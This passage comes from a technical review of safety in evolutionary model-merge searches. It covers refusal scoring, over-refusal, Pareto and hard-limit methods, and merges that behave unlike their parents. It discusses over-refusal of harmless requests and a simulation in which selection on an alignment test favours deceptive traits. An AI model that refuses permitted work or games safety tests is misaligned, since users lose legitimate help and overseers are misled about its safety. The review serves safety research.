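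Adding refusals helped LM-Cocktail much less than it helped the evolutionary search. The safe-response rate rose from 72.5% to 74.4% on the Mistral pair, from 92.6% to 94.1% on the Llama pair, and from 62.3% to 65.3% with three parents. This may be because the weights tend to stay fairly even under LM-Cocktail's formula, whatever the data contain. If the assistant's loss is 0.5 and the specialist's is 1.5, the assistant gets 73% of the weight. To get 90%, it would have to give each recorded token about nine times as much probability as the specialist does, on average. Pooling the data makes such a gap less likely, since the specialist should predict the domain answers better and the assistant should predict most of the refusals better.

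LM-Cocktail also never tests the merge it produces. The parents' separate losses don't reveal whether they interfere with each other when combined, whereas the evolutionary search scores the combined model. This probably matters more as parents are added. With three parents, the evolved merges were 11 to 16 points safer, while with the Llama pair the gap was only 2 points under TIES. LM-Cocktail would be a sensible first attempt for a pair like this one, because it needs only one pass over the examples by each parent, which takes far less computing than an evolutionary search.

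### What the search can and cannot learn from refusals

The method can only preserve refusals that some parent already gives. Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing every parent before merging. Their rule for discarding questions makes this limitation worse. If every parent answers questions about stalking, for example, the rule removes all of those questions, and the fitness score doesn't measure safety on the topic where the parents are weakest. Counting the discarded questions by topic would at least reveal the gap. Hammoud and colleagues also note that the parents need the same architecture and chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's).

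The choice of which refusals to copy is also questionable. According to the study's introduction, they come from the most aligned parents, but according to the method section, they are picked at random from every answer labelled safe. If the parents behaved on these questions as they did on BeaverTails, and independently of one another, MAmmoTH supplied over a third of the refusals for the Mistral pair, and the two specialists together supplied more than half for the three-parent merge.

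Some of those answers may not have been refusals. At the error rates quoted earlier for Llama Guard 2, which missed 39.1% of unsafe answers, nearly a third of the MAmmoTH answers it passed would be harmful. The search would then have rewarded merges for reproducing them. This estimate is rough because the judge's errors vary from model to model. A simple remedy is to take every refusal from the safest parent.

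Even when the recorded refusals are good, the score favors a merge that reproduces their wording over one that refuses in different words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless prompts appeared in only about 1% of replies. Llama is the assistant in Hammoud and colleagues' second pair, so a merge of that pair could probably earn much of its safety score by predicting that phrase.

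Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal and, separately, with one fixed, unrelated sentence. It learned both at about the same speed, within roughly 100 steps. They conclude that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite. In one of their tests, a Mistral-7B model trained on stock refusals gave harmful answers to 24% of prompts, which rose to 87% after further training on harmless data. When the refusals explained what was wrong with each request, the rates were lower but still rose from 11% to 70%.

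These experiments used fine-tuning, whereas a merge search only chooses among mixtures of behaviour that the parents already have. The merges also wrote their own answers in the final test, so the gains in the table don't come simply from predicting stock phrases. The larger concern is that people often fine-tune merges or merge them again, and nobody has tested how well refusals selected in this way survive that.

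OpenAI has moved away from rewarding refusals as such. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe answer gets more reward if it helps the user in some permitted way, such as by suggesting an alternative, so a curt refusal is no longer the best reply. In a controlled comparison, this training produced safer answers than refusal training on requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe answers on openly malicious ones.

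Hammoud and colleagues' fitness is a sum, so a large enough improvement on domain answers can make up for worse refusals. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this problem in a theoretical model of agents that weigh a task against a rule of conduct. With fixed weights, an agent almost always breaks the rule once the task is valuable enough. Safety drops at α = 1, which is the direction this model would predict. A merge search couldn't simply replace the sum with a product, because OpenAI's two scores describe the same answer, while the two terms in the merge fitness come from different questions. The search would need a judge to read each candidate's answers, which would slow every trial.

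Scoring each candidate with a judge would create a different risk, because the search may find merges whose unsafe answers the judge tends to miss. Hammoud and colleagues limit this risk by using the judge once before the search starts, instead of on every candidate. But Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals and graded the final merges. If it mistakes some kind of harmful answer for a refusal, the search can produce merges that give that kind of answer, and the test will count those answers as safe.

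A second judge could give quite different results. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judge models from different companies grade the answers of 21 models. The judges' results had a correlation of 0.99 for how often each model refused harmless prompts, but only 0.36 for how often each gave harmful answers. They disagreed mostly about answers that mixed a warning with some help, and merging a cautious model with a compliant one might well produce such answers.

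Both the search and the test here use safety scores from fixed prompts. Ma and colleagues found that such scores did not predict how well merged models withstand adversarial prompting.

### Did the merges refuse too much?

Hammoud and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Their test contains only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The safety metric in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) also counts polite refusals as safe, so the paper adds a separate over-refusal rate.

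The accuracy results don't show whether a merge refuses to answer questions. The benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the software that runs them normally compares the probabilities of the listed answers instead of having the model write a reply. A merge could therefore get full marks on a medical question that it would refuse to answer in conversation.

The domain half of the fitness gives some protection against over-refusal, because a merge likely to refuse ordinary biology questions would give the recorded answers low probability. But over-refusal mostly affects harmless requests that sound dangerous, and few exam questions are like that. One example from Al Hasan and Biswas is "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine programming question that Llama 2 declined to answer, treating it as a request to harm a living being.

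A high safe-response rate is also a poor predictor of over-refusal. Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts, and Mistral-7B only 0.04%. A merge built on Llama could therefore have inherited much more over-refusal than one built on Mistral.

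Merges that refuse more harmful prompts can also refuse more harmless ones than other merges of the same parents. Choudhary and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal in hand-set merges of two 1B models. Merges that refused 81% to 85% of adversarial harmful prompts answered only 73% to 81% of harmless ones, compared with 92.9% for the base model. In a second set, made with less refusal training data, one merge answered 92.4% of harmless prompts but refused only 29.2% of harmful ones. If searched merges behave similarly, some of the safety gained by scoring refusals could come from refusing more prompts of every kind. Testing the merges on a few hundred harmless but alarming prompts would show whether this happens. The same prompts, paired with helpful answers, could also serve as a third term in the fitness.

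### A simulation of selection on alignment tests

Once safety is part of the fitness, the search selects for a good score on a safety test, which may not mean the merged model is safe. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores this problem with an abstract model. That model includes no language models or merges, so it can illustrate the risk but can't show that the problem occurs in merge searches.

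Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. One is how well it scores on an alignment test, and the other is its true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores above zero on the test but has negative true value, whether or not anything intends to deceive. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation. If the two numbers follow a bivariate normal distribution centred on zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

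1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives a 25% share of deceptive beliefs when the test is unrelated to true value and about 10% when the correlation is 0.8. In the simulation with ρ = 0, selection raised the share from 25% to about 35% because it removed beliefs that scored badly, and half of those that scored well were harmful. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained.

Eicher also ran a version with three clusters of beliefs: benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average test score. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final population counted as deceptive. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a threefold increase. The final count includes every belief with a good score and negative value. Some of those would have come from the neutral cluster, whose average value was barely above zero, so part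 of the 32% was probably there from the start.

A merge search could have the same problem if two candidates predict the recorded refusals equally well but only one refuses requests that the set doesn't cover. Both would get the same safety score, so domain performance or chance would decide which one wins. How often this happens depends on how closely the safety score tracks real safety among the candidates, which nobody has measured.

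Eicher also simulated some remedies. Gradually making the test a better guide to true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the population's true value when used on its own. Combining both remedies with random mutation worked best, cutting the deceptive share by about 9 points and raising true value without lowering test scores. The sizes of these effects don't carry over to merged models, because the simulated beliefs act independently and their effects add up, which is unlikely to hold for a merged model's weights. A developer who refreshes the harmful questions between generations should still check that the new ones predict safety on a separate test better than the old ones did.

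## Safety limits, trade-off curves and restricted recipes

A search can take account of refusals without adding capability and safety into one score. It can reject any candidate below a minimum level of safety, or return several trade-offs between the two for a person to choose from. A developer can also restrict the recipes so that they can't freely change the weights that refusals depend on. Researchers have tried all of these ideas on related systems, but hardly ever in a search over merges.

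### One choice under different rules

Suppose a search has built four merges with the following invented scores, both in percent.

| Candidate | Capability | Safe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 96 |
| B | 58 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 60 |
| D | 55 | 76 |

Scoring only capability selects C. A hard minimum of 75% on safety rules out C and selects B, the most capable of the other three. A Pareto search returns A, B and C, dropping D because B is better on both measures. The developer then decides how much capability to give up for safety.

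A weighted sum can't select B at all. Take the score

capability + w · safety

where w sets how much safety counts. B scores 58 + 80w and A scores 50 + 96w, so B beats A only if w is below 0.5. C scores 70 + 60w, so B beats C only if w is above 0.6. No value of w meets both conditions. As the developer raises w, the winner changes from C to A at about 0.56, and the safe-response rate jumps from 60% to 96% with nothing in between.

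On a graph of the two scores, B lies just below the straight line from A to C, which passes through a safety of 81.6% at B's capability. A weighted sum selects only candidates at the outer corners of the front, so it misses any in a dent, such as B. Nobody appears to have measured how often the trade-off between capability and refusals has such dents in real merges.

A restriction on recipes limits which merges the search can build. Suppose only A and D leave the protected weights unchanged. A search for capability would then select D, which is worse than B on both measures. The restriction can exclude good merges because it applies to the recipe, not to how the merge behaves.

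### Hard limits

A search can only enforce a limit on the measured safe-response rate, which depends partly on luck. With 200 prompts, a merge whose true rate is 72% would pass a 75% limit about one time in five. If a search tried hundreds of such merges, many would pass. The developer can set the limit a few points above the rate they need and retest the winning merge on new prompts.

Early in an evolutionary search, every candidate may fail the safety limit. If the program rejects them all, CMA-ES has no ranking to learn from. A common solution is to rank failing candidates below all passing ones, and to order the failing ones by how far they miss the limit.

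*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a hard limit on changes to an evolving external filter for a language model, not to a merge. The filter consists of a file of rules and a safety prompt. In each round, another model reads up to eight failures and proposes one change, such as a new pattern to block. The program can accept the change only if the new version leads to no more unsafe answers and no more refusals of harmless requests on a development set than the previous version did. Otherwise, it restores the previous version exactly. The condition on harmless requests would be worth copying in a merge search to guard against over-refusal.

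A merge search could use the safest parent as its reference, but requiring the merge to be at least as safe as that parent would probably be too strict. Hammoud and colleagues' safest merge of the Llama pair gave safe answers to 97.3% of prompts, compared with 97.9% for Llama itself, so this rule would have rejected the merge over about ten answers out of 1,733. Allowing a drop of 2 percentage points would have admitted their main safety-scored TIES and DARE-TIES merges of that pair, but no merge of the Mistral pair.

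Limiting the predicted damage from a merge is another option, and it avoids testing every candidate. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) describes adding a "fast-thinking" task vector to a model that makes recommendations. The method estimates how much each attention head (a separate unit within the attention part of a layer) matters to the model's reasoning and how sensitive that head is to change. It then applies as much of the task vector as possible while keeping the total estimated risk under a cap. A formula gives the best coefficients directly, so no search is needed. The cap protects reasoning, so a version that protects refusals would need its own estimate of which heads matter.

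### Searching for a range of trade-offs

NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II) is a widely used Pareto search. It sorts the candidates into fronts. The first is the Pareto front, the second holds the candidates that would form the Pareto front if the first were removed, and so on. In the example, A, B and C form the first front and D the second. The algorithm ranks candidates by front and, within a front, ranks those with few close neighbours higher, which keeps the population spread along the trade-off. It then combines and randomly alters the higher-ranked candidates to make new ones.

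Merge searches have used Pareto methods since at least 2024, but for trade-offs between capabilities or between capability and cost. *It's Morphing Time* (2024) treats each evaluation task as an objective, and Mencattini and colleagues suggest NSGA-II for task scores in MERGE³. *AP-BMM* (2025) describes a search for trade-offs between capability and cost. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also traces a trade-off curve, but its safety tests came afterwards and did not guide the choice of merge. Akiba and colleagues proposed NSGA-II for layer searches with several objectives, and Song and Zheng recommend it for merges that must balance safety against reasoning, but neither team reports running such a search.

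Agarwal and colleagues compared their Bayesian search with 100 random recipes in 12 settings, running each method ten times. They measured hypervolume, the area or volume of score combinations that a front matches or beats, and the Bayesian search did better in 11 settings. The two methods were nearly equal with two parents and a single mixing weight, but with three parents and eight numbers to set, the Bayesian search reached more than twice the hypervolume of the random recipes for Llama (0.0634 against 0.0289). A developer who wants a safety curve for two parents and one mixing weight could therefore probably test a few dozen values of that weight and plot the results instead of running a Bayesian search.

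One published search, *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026), uses safety as a Pareto objective, but it doesn't produce an ordinary merge. The team trained two adapters for LLaMA-2-7B, one for helpfulness and one for safety. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. A small network then sets how much of each adapter to use at every layer. The team evolved this network for 30 generations of 20 versions, using one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety.

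The mix therefore changes with the prompt, whereas an ordinary merge must use the same mix for harmless and dangerous questions. In a separate test, Kong and colleagues found that choosing the best mix for each prompt raised the combined score by up to 13% over a fixed mix.

The team compared the evolved networks with plain interpolation between the adapters. When helpfulness and safety counted equally, the evolved networks scored 0.613 on a scale from 0 to 1, and interpolation scored 0.517. When only safety counted, both scored 0.960. The search found better compromises, but nothing safer than the safety adapter alone. Kong and colleagues conclude that the adapters' own safety limits what any mix of them can achieve. The search produced a slightly worse front with NSGA-II than with the team's own selection rule, which picks the candidates that add most to the hypervolume.

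One of their sample prompts asked how to hack a computer network. The most helpful setting gave operational advice, the safest gave a bare refusal, and a balanced setting refused but suggested legitimate resources. The balanced answer scored 0.74 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness, compared with 0.79 and 0.30 for the bare refusal. A developer who saw only the safest setting wouldn't know how much more helpful the model could be with slightly less safety. But publishing the range of settings is a risk, since Kong and colleagues warn that anyone with the adapters and the evolved networks could easily select a less safe one.

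*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) ran NSGA-II on adapters for a single model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The search started from 32 adapters with small random weights and evolved them for 50 generations. Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty were separate objectives, and Llama Guard 3 judged harmlessness. The search made new adapters by adding random changes, and sometimes also averaged two adapters. Averaging resembles merging, but this search develops new behaviour from scratch, while a merge search has to work with parent models that are already trained.

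Over 30 runs, the evolved adapters gave safe answers to a median of 91.2% of 500 adversarial prompts. CMA-ES with a weighted sum of the same objectives reached 88.8% with equal computing time, and the best Pareto method from earlier work reached 90.7%. Choosing the adapter with the most emphasis on safety raised the rate to 93.8% but slightly lowered general quality scores. These gains are modest, and Llama Guard 3 scored the answers in both the search and this test. The results don't include a score for the unmodified Mistral model, so they don't show whether the search made it safer.

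Its main benefit was offering a choice of adapters. Each run kept an average of 187, ranging from very helpful ones with a harmlessness score of 0.76 to cautious ones scoring above 0.95. Helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at −0.67 across these adapters. As with the Automerger scores, selection may explain part of this correlation, because the archive discards candidates beaten on every objective.

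As of early December 2026, no published search for an ordinary merge (one fixed set of weights) appears to have used refusals as a Pareto objective or a hard limit. Results from adapters suggest that a Pareto search is feasible, but they don't show how wide a range of trade-offs a given set of parent models would offer.

### Protecting the weights that matter for safety

The simplest restriction limits the size of the mixing weights. Requiring them to be positive and sum to 1 would rule out the amplification in Akiba and colleagues' winning recipe, whether or not it was harmful. Protecting particular layers is harder, because the layers that matter for refusals differ between models.

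*LED-Merging* (2025) uses gradients to find the neurons most important for safety and for each task, then keeps the two groups separate during merging. Merging a safety-trained Llama-3-8B with a code specialist this way gave an attack success rate of 14.75% on HarmBench, compared with 21.50% for the safety-trained model and 61.25% for the code specialist. A merge with a maths specialist solved 52.39% of GSM8K problems, far below the specialist's 79.00%. TIES, which has no such protection, scored a similar 53.01%, so the protection probably didn't cause the drop. The method doesn't search over recipes, but a search could adjust the mixing weights while keeping the two groups separate.

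*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) takes a model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning and mixes in layers from a safe model wherever a test finds that a layer has drifted. It repairs one fine-tuned model and does not search over recipes.

The test begins by subtracting the base model's weights W from those of its safety-trained version, layer by layer. If V is that difference and ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to the layer, the method computes

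C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cos(ΔW, C · ΔW)

Multiplying by C mainly keeps the part of the change that lies in directions the safety-trained model also used. A ρ near 1 means the fine-tuning stayed close to those directions. If ρ falls below a threshold, the method replaces the layer's change with a weighted average of that change and the safe model's change. The best thresholds were typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

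For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on maths raised the share of harmful answers on the DirectHarm test from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE lowered it to 8.8%, and maths accuracy stayed at about 78%. When drift was measured by distance instead of direction, harmful answers fell only to 17.4% and accuracy dropped to 42.1%. Mixing weights that summed to 1 generally worked better than weights with a larger sum.

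A merge search could apply the same test to every layer of a candidate and reject or repair those that fail. This would take little compute, since the test runs on an ordinary processor and doesn't require the model to generate answers. But V includes every difference between the safety-trained model and its base, including the ability to follow instructions, so a high ρ doesn't prove that the merged model still refuses harmful requests. The thresholds also come from models fine-tuned with adapters and may not suit merges.

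*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) describes a search that chooses how to restrict the merge. The options include merging only the attention weights, only the other weights, or the whole model. However, the merged models are classifiers that detect harmful text for other systems, so the results don't show how merging affects refusals.

### A conditional bound on lost refusals

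Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, offer a mathematical bound on how much safety a model can lose as it evolves. They use "evolution" to mean further training of a single safety-trained model, by gradient descent, on problems it generates for itself. They don't merge models or keep a population of them. Without protection, 500 steps of this training lowered refusal rates in three small models from 96–99% to about 70–75%.

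To prevent this, the team used transcoders, which are small networks that break a layer's activity into separate features. They identified the features that push the model toward refusing, fewer than 2% of the total, and called them the safety circuit. During training, a penalty called the anchor loss grows as the activity of those features moves away from its original pattern. If the anchor loss is no more than ε at the end, the theorem gives

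|change in average refusal probability| ≤ C · √ε

Here C is a constant that depends on the size of the circuit, how large the features' activity can become, and how quickly that activity changes with the weights. Cutting the anchor loss to a quarter would halve the bound.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will keep the anchor loss small. The paper also gives no value for C, so nobody can turn the bound into a number of lost refusals. More seriously, the proof assumes that the probability of refusing depends primarily on the safety circuit. In the team's experiment, switching the circuit off in the Llama model lowered refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%. About half the refusals survived without the circuit, so changes elsewhere in the model could affect refusals too.

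The measured results are more persuasive than the bound. Refusal rates stayed above 95% in all three models, and their capabilities improved about as much as without protection. In a run of 5,000 steps, the protected model refused 95.8% of harmful prompts and the unprotected one refused 61.2%. Their capability scores were 45.4% and 45.8%, respectively. Part of the difference in refusals may come from greater caution in general, since the team reports only that refusals of harmless prompts stayed below 18%.

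As it stands, the method does not cover merging, because it needs an objective that gradient descent can optimize, and a merge search uses only scores. The inequality compares the activity of two models, so a search could in principle measure each candidate's anchor loss and reject those above a limit. But the circuit and transcoders come from the original model, so someone would first have to check that they still describe a model merged from it and other parents.

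### The cost of testing every candidate

EvoPref tests 32 adapters on 256 prompts each in every generation, which comes to 409,600 answers over 50 generations. Kong and colleagues also say that evaluating generated answers is their main bottleneck. Their search for helpfulness and safety took 30 GPU-hours, on top of 25 to train the adapters. Scoring recorded refusals, as Hammoud and colleagues did, takes less compute, but a limit on that score would apply only to a proxy for safe behaviour.

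Each test also takes more compute on a larger model. *αTransfer* (2026) proposes searching for mixing weights on a smaller model and transferring them to the larger one. Anyone using this shortcut for safety would need to check that the weights affect refusals in the same way at both sizes. They may not, since in Ma and colleagues' merges, a maths specialist affected refusals differently even in assistants of similar size.

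A hard safety limit can require much less testing than a Pareto search, which needs a safety score for every candidate. The developer can run an ordinary capability search, save all the recipes, and then test the merges for safety, starting with the most capable, until one passes. If a fraction p of the candidates would pass, and passing is unrelated to capability, this takes 1/p tests on average, or ten if one candidate in ten is safe enough. The recipes take up almost no space, and the program can rebuild any merge from its recipe.

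If the most capable merges tend to be the least safe, the developer will need more tests. If the search has converged on unsafe recipes, it may not have tried any that pass, and the developer would have to repeat it with safety included in the selection. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar two-stage check for capability. They search using 30% of each benchmark, then retest only the merges on the front using the other 70%.

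## Whether a searched merge behaves like any of its parents

Testing many merges for safety is expensive, and the parents have often passed safety tests already. It would save a lot of work if a developer could assume that a merge behaves like the models it came from. That assumption could mean any of three things:

- The merge's average score lies between its parents' scores.
- On each prompt, the merge answers as at least one of its parents would.
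- The merge produces its answers by the same internal means as its parents.

A merge can satisfy one of these claims and fail the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Averages and individual answers

Suppose two parents and their merge each receive the same six harmful requests, with these invented results.

| Request | Parent A | Parent B | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a prescription | refuses | refuses | answers |
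| Track an ex-partner's phone | refuses | refuses | answers |
| Write a phishing email | refuses | answers | refuses |
| Set up a fake charity | refuses | answers | refuses |
| Sell stolen card numbers | refuses | answers | refuses |
| Harass a colleague online | answers | answers | refuses |
| Share refused | 83% | 33% | 67% |

The merge's overall refusal rate, in the bottom row, is between its parents' rates, but a developer who looked only at that row would miss where the merge differs from both parents. It helps to forge a prescription and to track someone's phone, which both parents refuse to do. It also refuses to help with harassment, though both parents help with it.

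Overall failure rates can sometimes prove that a merge failed on prompts that every parent handled safely. If one parent fails on 10% of prompts and the other on 20%, then at most 30% of prompts make either parent fail. A merge that fails on 35% must have failed on some prompts that both parents handled safely. The published refusal rates for searched merges are not low enough to prove this. Even the three-parent merge that refused less often than every parent gave unsafe answers to only about 51% of prompts, less than the sum of its parents' rates (63%). Hammoud and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, so counting those on which only the merge was unsafe would show whether this happened, but they report only overall rates.

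### What searched merges did

Akiba and colleagues plotted which of the 250 Japanese maths test problems each 7B model solved. The merges' pattern resembled their parents' on the first 15 problems, but the merges also solved some later problems that none of the parents solved, for example among problems 20 to 30.

The 7B totals alone could not have shown this, because the three parents solved 24, 46 and 75 problems, which could be up to 145 different problems, and the weight-mixed merge solved 130. At 13B, the Japanese parent solved 33 problems and the maths parent 20, so together they solved at most 53 different problems. The weight-mixed merge solved 78, so at least 25 of those were problems that neither parent solved.

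These answers had to be in Japanese to count. The 13B maths parent, MetaMath, scores 72.3% on English problems of the same kind, so the merge's new ability may mostly combine one parent's maths with the other's Japanese.

Such combinations could also affect safety. One parent might have accurate information about a dangerous subject but refuse to discuss it, while another answers any question but gets the facts wrong. A merge that combined the first parent's knowledge with the second's compliance would give harmful answers that neither parent gives. No one has tested whether searched merges do this.

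Searched merges can also perform outside their parents' range on tasks that the search did not score. The 7B weight-mixed merge scored 89.5 on JSQuAD, a Japanese reading test, where its best parent scored 84.6. On JAQKET, a Japanese quiz, it scored 77.7 against 69.0 for the best parent. The 7B layer-searched merge scored below both of its parents on the same tests, with 66.8 on JSQuAD and 54.3 on JAQKET, where the weaker parent scored 73.9 and 68.0. Both searches had the same goal, and a developer could not have predicted the direction of the change from the parents' scores.

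An average over several tests can rise above the parents' averages even when the merge stays within their range on every test. This happened when Abrantes and colleagues used M2N2 to combine a maths model with a web-shopping agent:

| Model | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 merge | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

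The merge has the best average, but it lost almost half of the maths parent's score. An average over several safety tests could hide a loss of the same size.

M2N2's image experiment is the best-known evidence that a merge keeps abilities nobody selected for. The experiment merged one image generator trained on Japanese prompts with three trained mainly on English ones, and scored the candidates only on Japanese captions. The winning merge then generated two images for each of 100 captions, one from the Japanese text and one from an English translation. The similarity score between the two images was 0.787 for the merge, compared with 0.701 for the Japanese parent and at most 0.584 for the other parents.

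This is a good result, but the design made it easier to achieve. The team kept the Japanese parent's text encoder, which processes the prompt, unchanged and merged only the networks that generate the image, so the encoder could not lose any English it already handled. The test also measures consistency between languages, so two equally wrong pictures would score well. In a language model, a search usually mixes all the weights, so no unchanged component protects refusals.

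### What hand-set merges did

People chose the recipes for all the merges in this part by hand, so they show what combining weights can do, but not how often a search would select such a result.

The equal-weight merges by Choudhary and colleagues kept most of the refusing parent's refusals but lost almost all of the other parent's ability to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale. The grading parent was right 77.0% of the time and the merges at most 12.9%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. Presumably the merges often refused instead of giving a grade.

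The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.011), but the refusing parent's was four to five times larger in every layer. Where the parents' changes had opposite signs, the refusing parent's change outweighed the other's 73.5% of the time. Equal mixing weights therefore didn't give the parents equal influence.

When the team trained the refusing parent on less data, the DARE-TIES merge lost most of both skills. It graded 20.0% of requests correctly and refused 29.2% of adversarial prompts, while each parent scored 77.0% on its own task. Both merge scores lie between the parents' scores, so the claim about averages holds. But the merge would have failed tests of both skills, even though each parent would have passed the test of the skill it was trained for.

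Gilestro looked for conditions under which merges do better or worse than all their parents. He trained specialists in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, using adapters on a shared base model. With a 0.5-billion-weight model, the merge scored 65% overall and the best specialist scored 59%. With a 7-billion-weight model, the scores were 87% and 81%. Only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task. On harder tasks, the 7-billion-weight merge only matched the best specialist, at 41%, and a merge of 1.7-billion-weight models scored below the best specialist in every run.

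Merges failed badly when their parents had learned opposite answers to the same question. Gilestro trained pairs of models to sort lists when no direction was given. One model in each pair always sorted in ascending order and the other in descending order. At full conflict, the merges did worse than both parents instead of following one parent's rule, scoring 2%, 12% and 16% in three runs, compared with 23% to 25% for either parent. Longer training on unrelated tasks caused no such damage.

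Merging doesn't always do the most damage on harmful requests, where a cautious assistant would refuse and a permissive specialist would comply. Gilestro did not test this, but in Choudhary and colleagues' results, the parents disagreed about nearly all the adversarial prompts, and the merges still kept most of the refusals with the full training data. Disagreement between the parents shows where the merge is hard to predict, but not which parent it will resemble.

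Merges that beat all their parents may be uncommon outside such controlled experiments. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, 2026) found that methods designed to reduce interference typically did not notably improve on the base model. Song and Zheng describe an earlier version, which covered six methods and four models and found that only plain addition of task vectors reliably improved performance.

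A merge can also score well on average and still produce broken text. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, merging them to suit different human preferences. They found that a merge could produce stretches of repetitive or incoherent text even when its overall performance seemed to improve. Searched merges may have the same problem, since Akiba and colleagues mention that some of theirs gave logically incoherent answers. Broken text complicates safety tests because a judge model may label a garbled answer safe.

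### Whether the merge works the same way inside

Theory gives some reason to expect a merge to work much as its parents do. Song and Zheng cite research which found that when two models can be averaged without raising the loss, they tend to rely on similar internal mechanisms. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually meet that condition, which is why merging them works. But the condition concerns one particular loss, so two parents can share their mechanisms for maths and still have quite different ones for refusing.

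Choudhary and colleagues looked for such differences in their hand-set merges of Gemma-3-1B, which has 104 attention heads. For each model, they searched for the smallest set of heads that would keep its performance within 3% of the original when they replaced the output of each head outside the set with its average. The grading parent needed 76 heads and the refusing parent 63. Neither parent needed 11 of the model's heads, but each merge needed between four and eight of those 11. The team concludes that merging reorganizes how the model computes its answers.

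That would be strong evidence against the claim of shared internal means, but the method is noisy. The team ran the head search once per model and cautions that other sets of heads might work equally well. SLERP and plain averaging produced almost the same model here, because the parents' weights were so similar that the SLERP software switched to ordinary averaging. Yet the search found eight newly needed heads in the averaged merge and five in the SLERP merge. Of the 30 heads that only the grading parent needed, 13 were still necessary in one merge and 20 in the other. Differences that large between near-identical models must come mostly from the search, so a few newly needed heads could also be an artefact.

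There is stronger evidence that keeping a parent's heads does not preserve its behaviour. The merges still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading parent needed, but none could grade harm.

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, compared the internals and behaviour of merged models. They merged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its maths and coding versions, using five standard methods with hand-set recipes. On benchmarks, the merges mostly scored between their parents, although those made with TIES and DARE-TIES often scored below both. They then trained simple classifiers to read linguistic properties, such as word structure and grammar, from each model's last layer. Nearly all the merges with the maths model scored higher than both parents on these measures.

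The two kinds of score were only weakly related, so a merge with richer internal information was not reliably a better model. Such classifiers can detect information that the model does not use. The looped model, likewise, still represented harm internally after it had stopped refusing. Confirming that a merge can recognize harmful requests therefore does not show whether it refuses them.

### The base model as a safety floor

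The detailed results in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* do not quite support its "Safety Floor" argument, even for the hand-set blends it studied. The argument is that no blend of a base model with its instruction-tuned version can be less safe than the base. If that were true, the parents' tests would be much more useful, because a developer could test the base model and know the worst case.

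All nine blends of Qwen-2.5-7B scored 57.8 to 59.3 on the ToxiGen safety test, below the base model's 60.3 and far below the instruction-tuned model's 82.8. All nine blends of Gemma-3-12B scored higher than both parents on hazardous knowledge, where higher is worse. The differences from the base model are small, at most 2.6 points, and could partly be noise. Nine blends of the same two models are also not independent tests. The results are compatible with blends being at least approximately as safe as the base model, but they contradict the claim that no blend scores worse than the base.

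The Gemma results also show that a blend can fall to that floor quickly. The capability scores in this table are for the SLERP blends.

| Share of instruction-tuned model | ToxiGen (higher is safer) | Hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 42.4 | 19.4 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 40.7 |
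| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 41.4 | 76.2 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 39.8 | 77.1 |

The blend with 10% base model followed instructions almost as well as the instruction-tuned parent but scored 58 on ToxiGen, compared with the parent's 86. The blend with 40% base model had the highest MMLU-Pro score, above both parents, but did no better than the base model on ToxiGen. A search that scored these nine blends only on general knowledge would have chosen the 40% blend.

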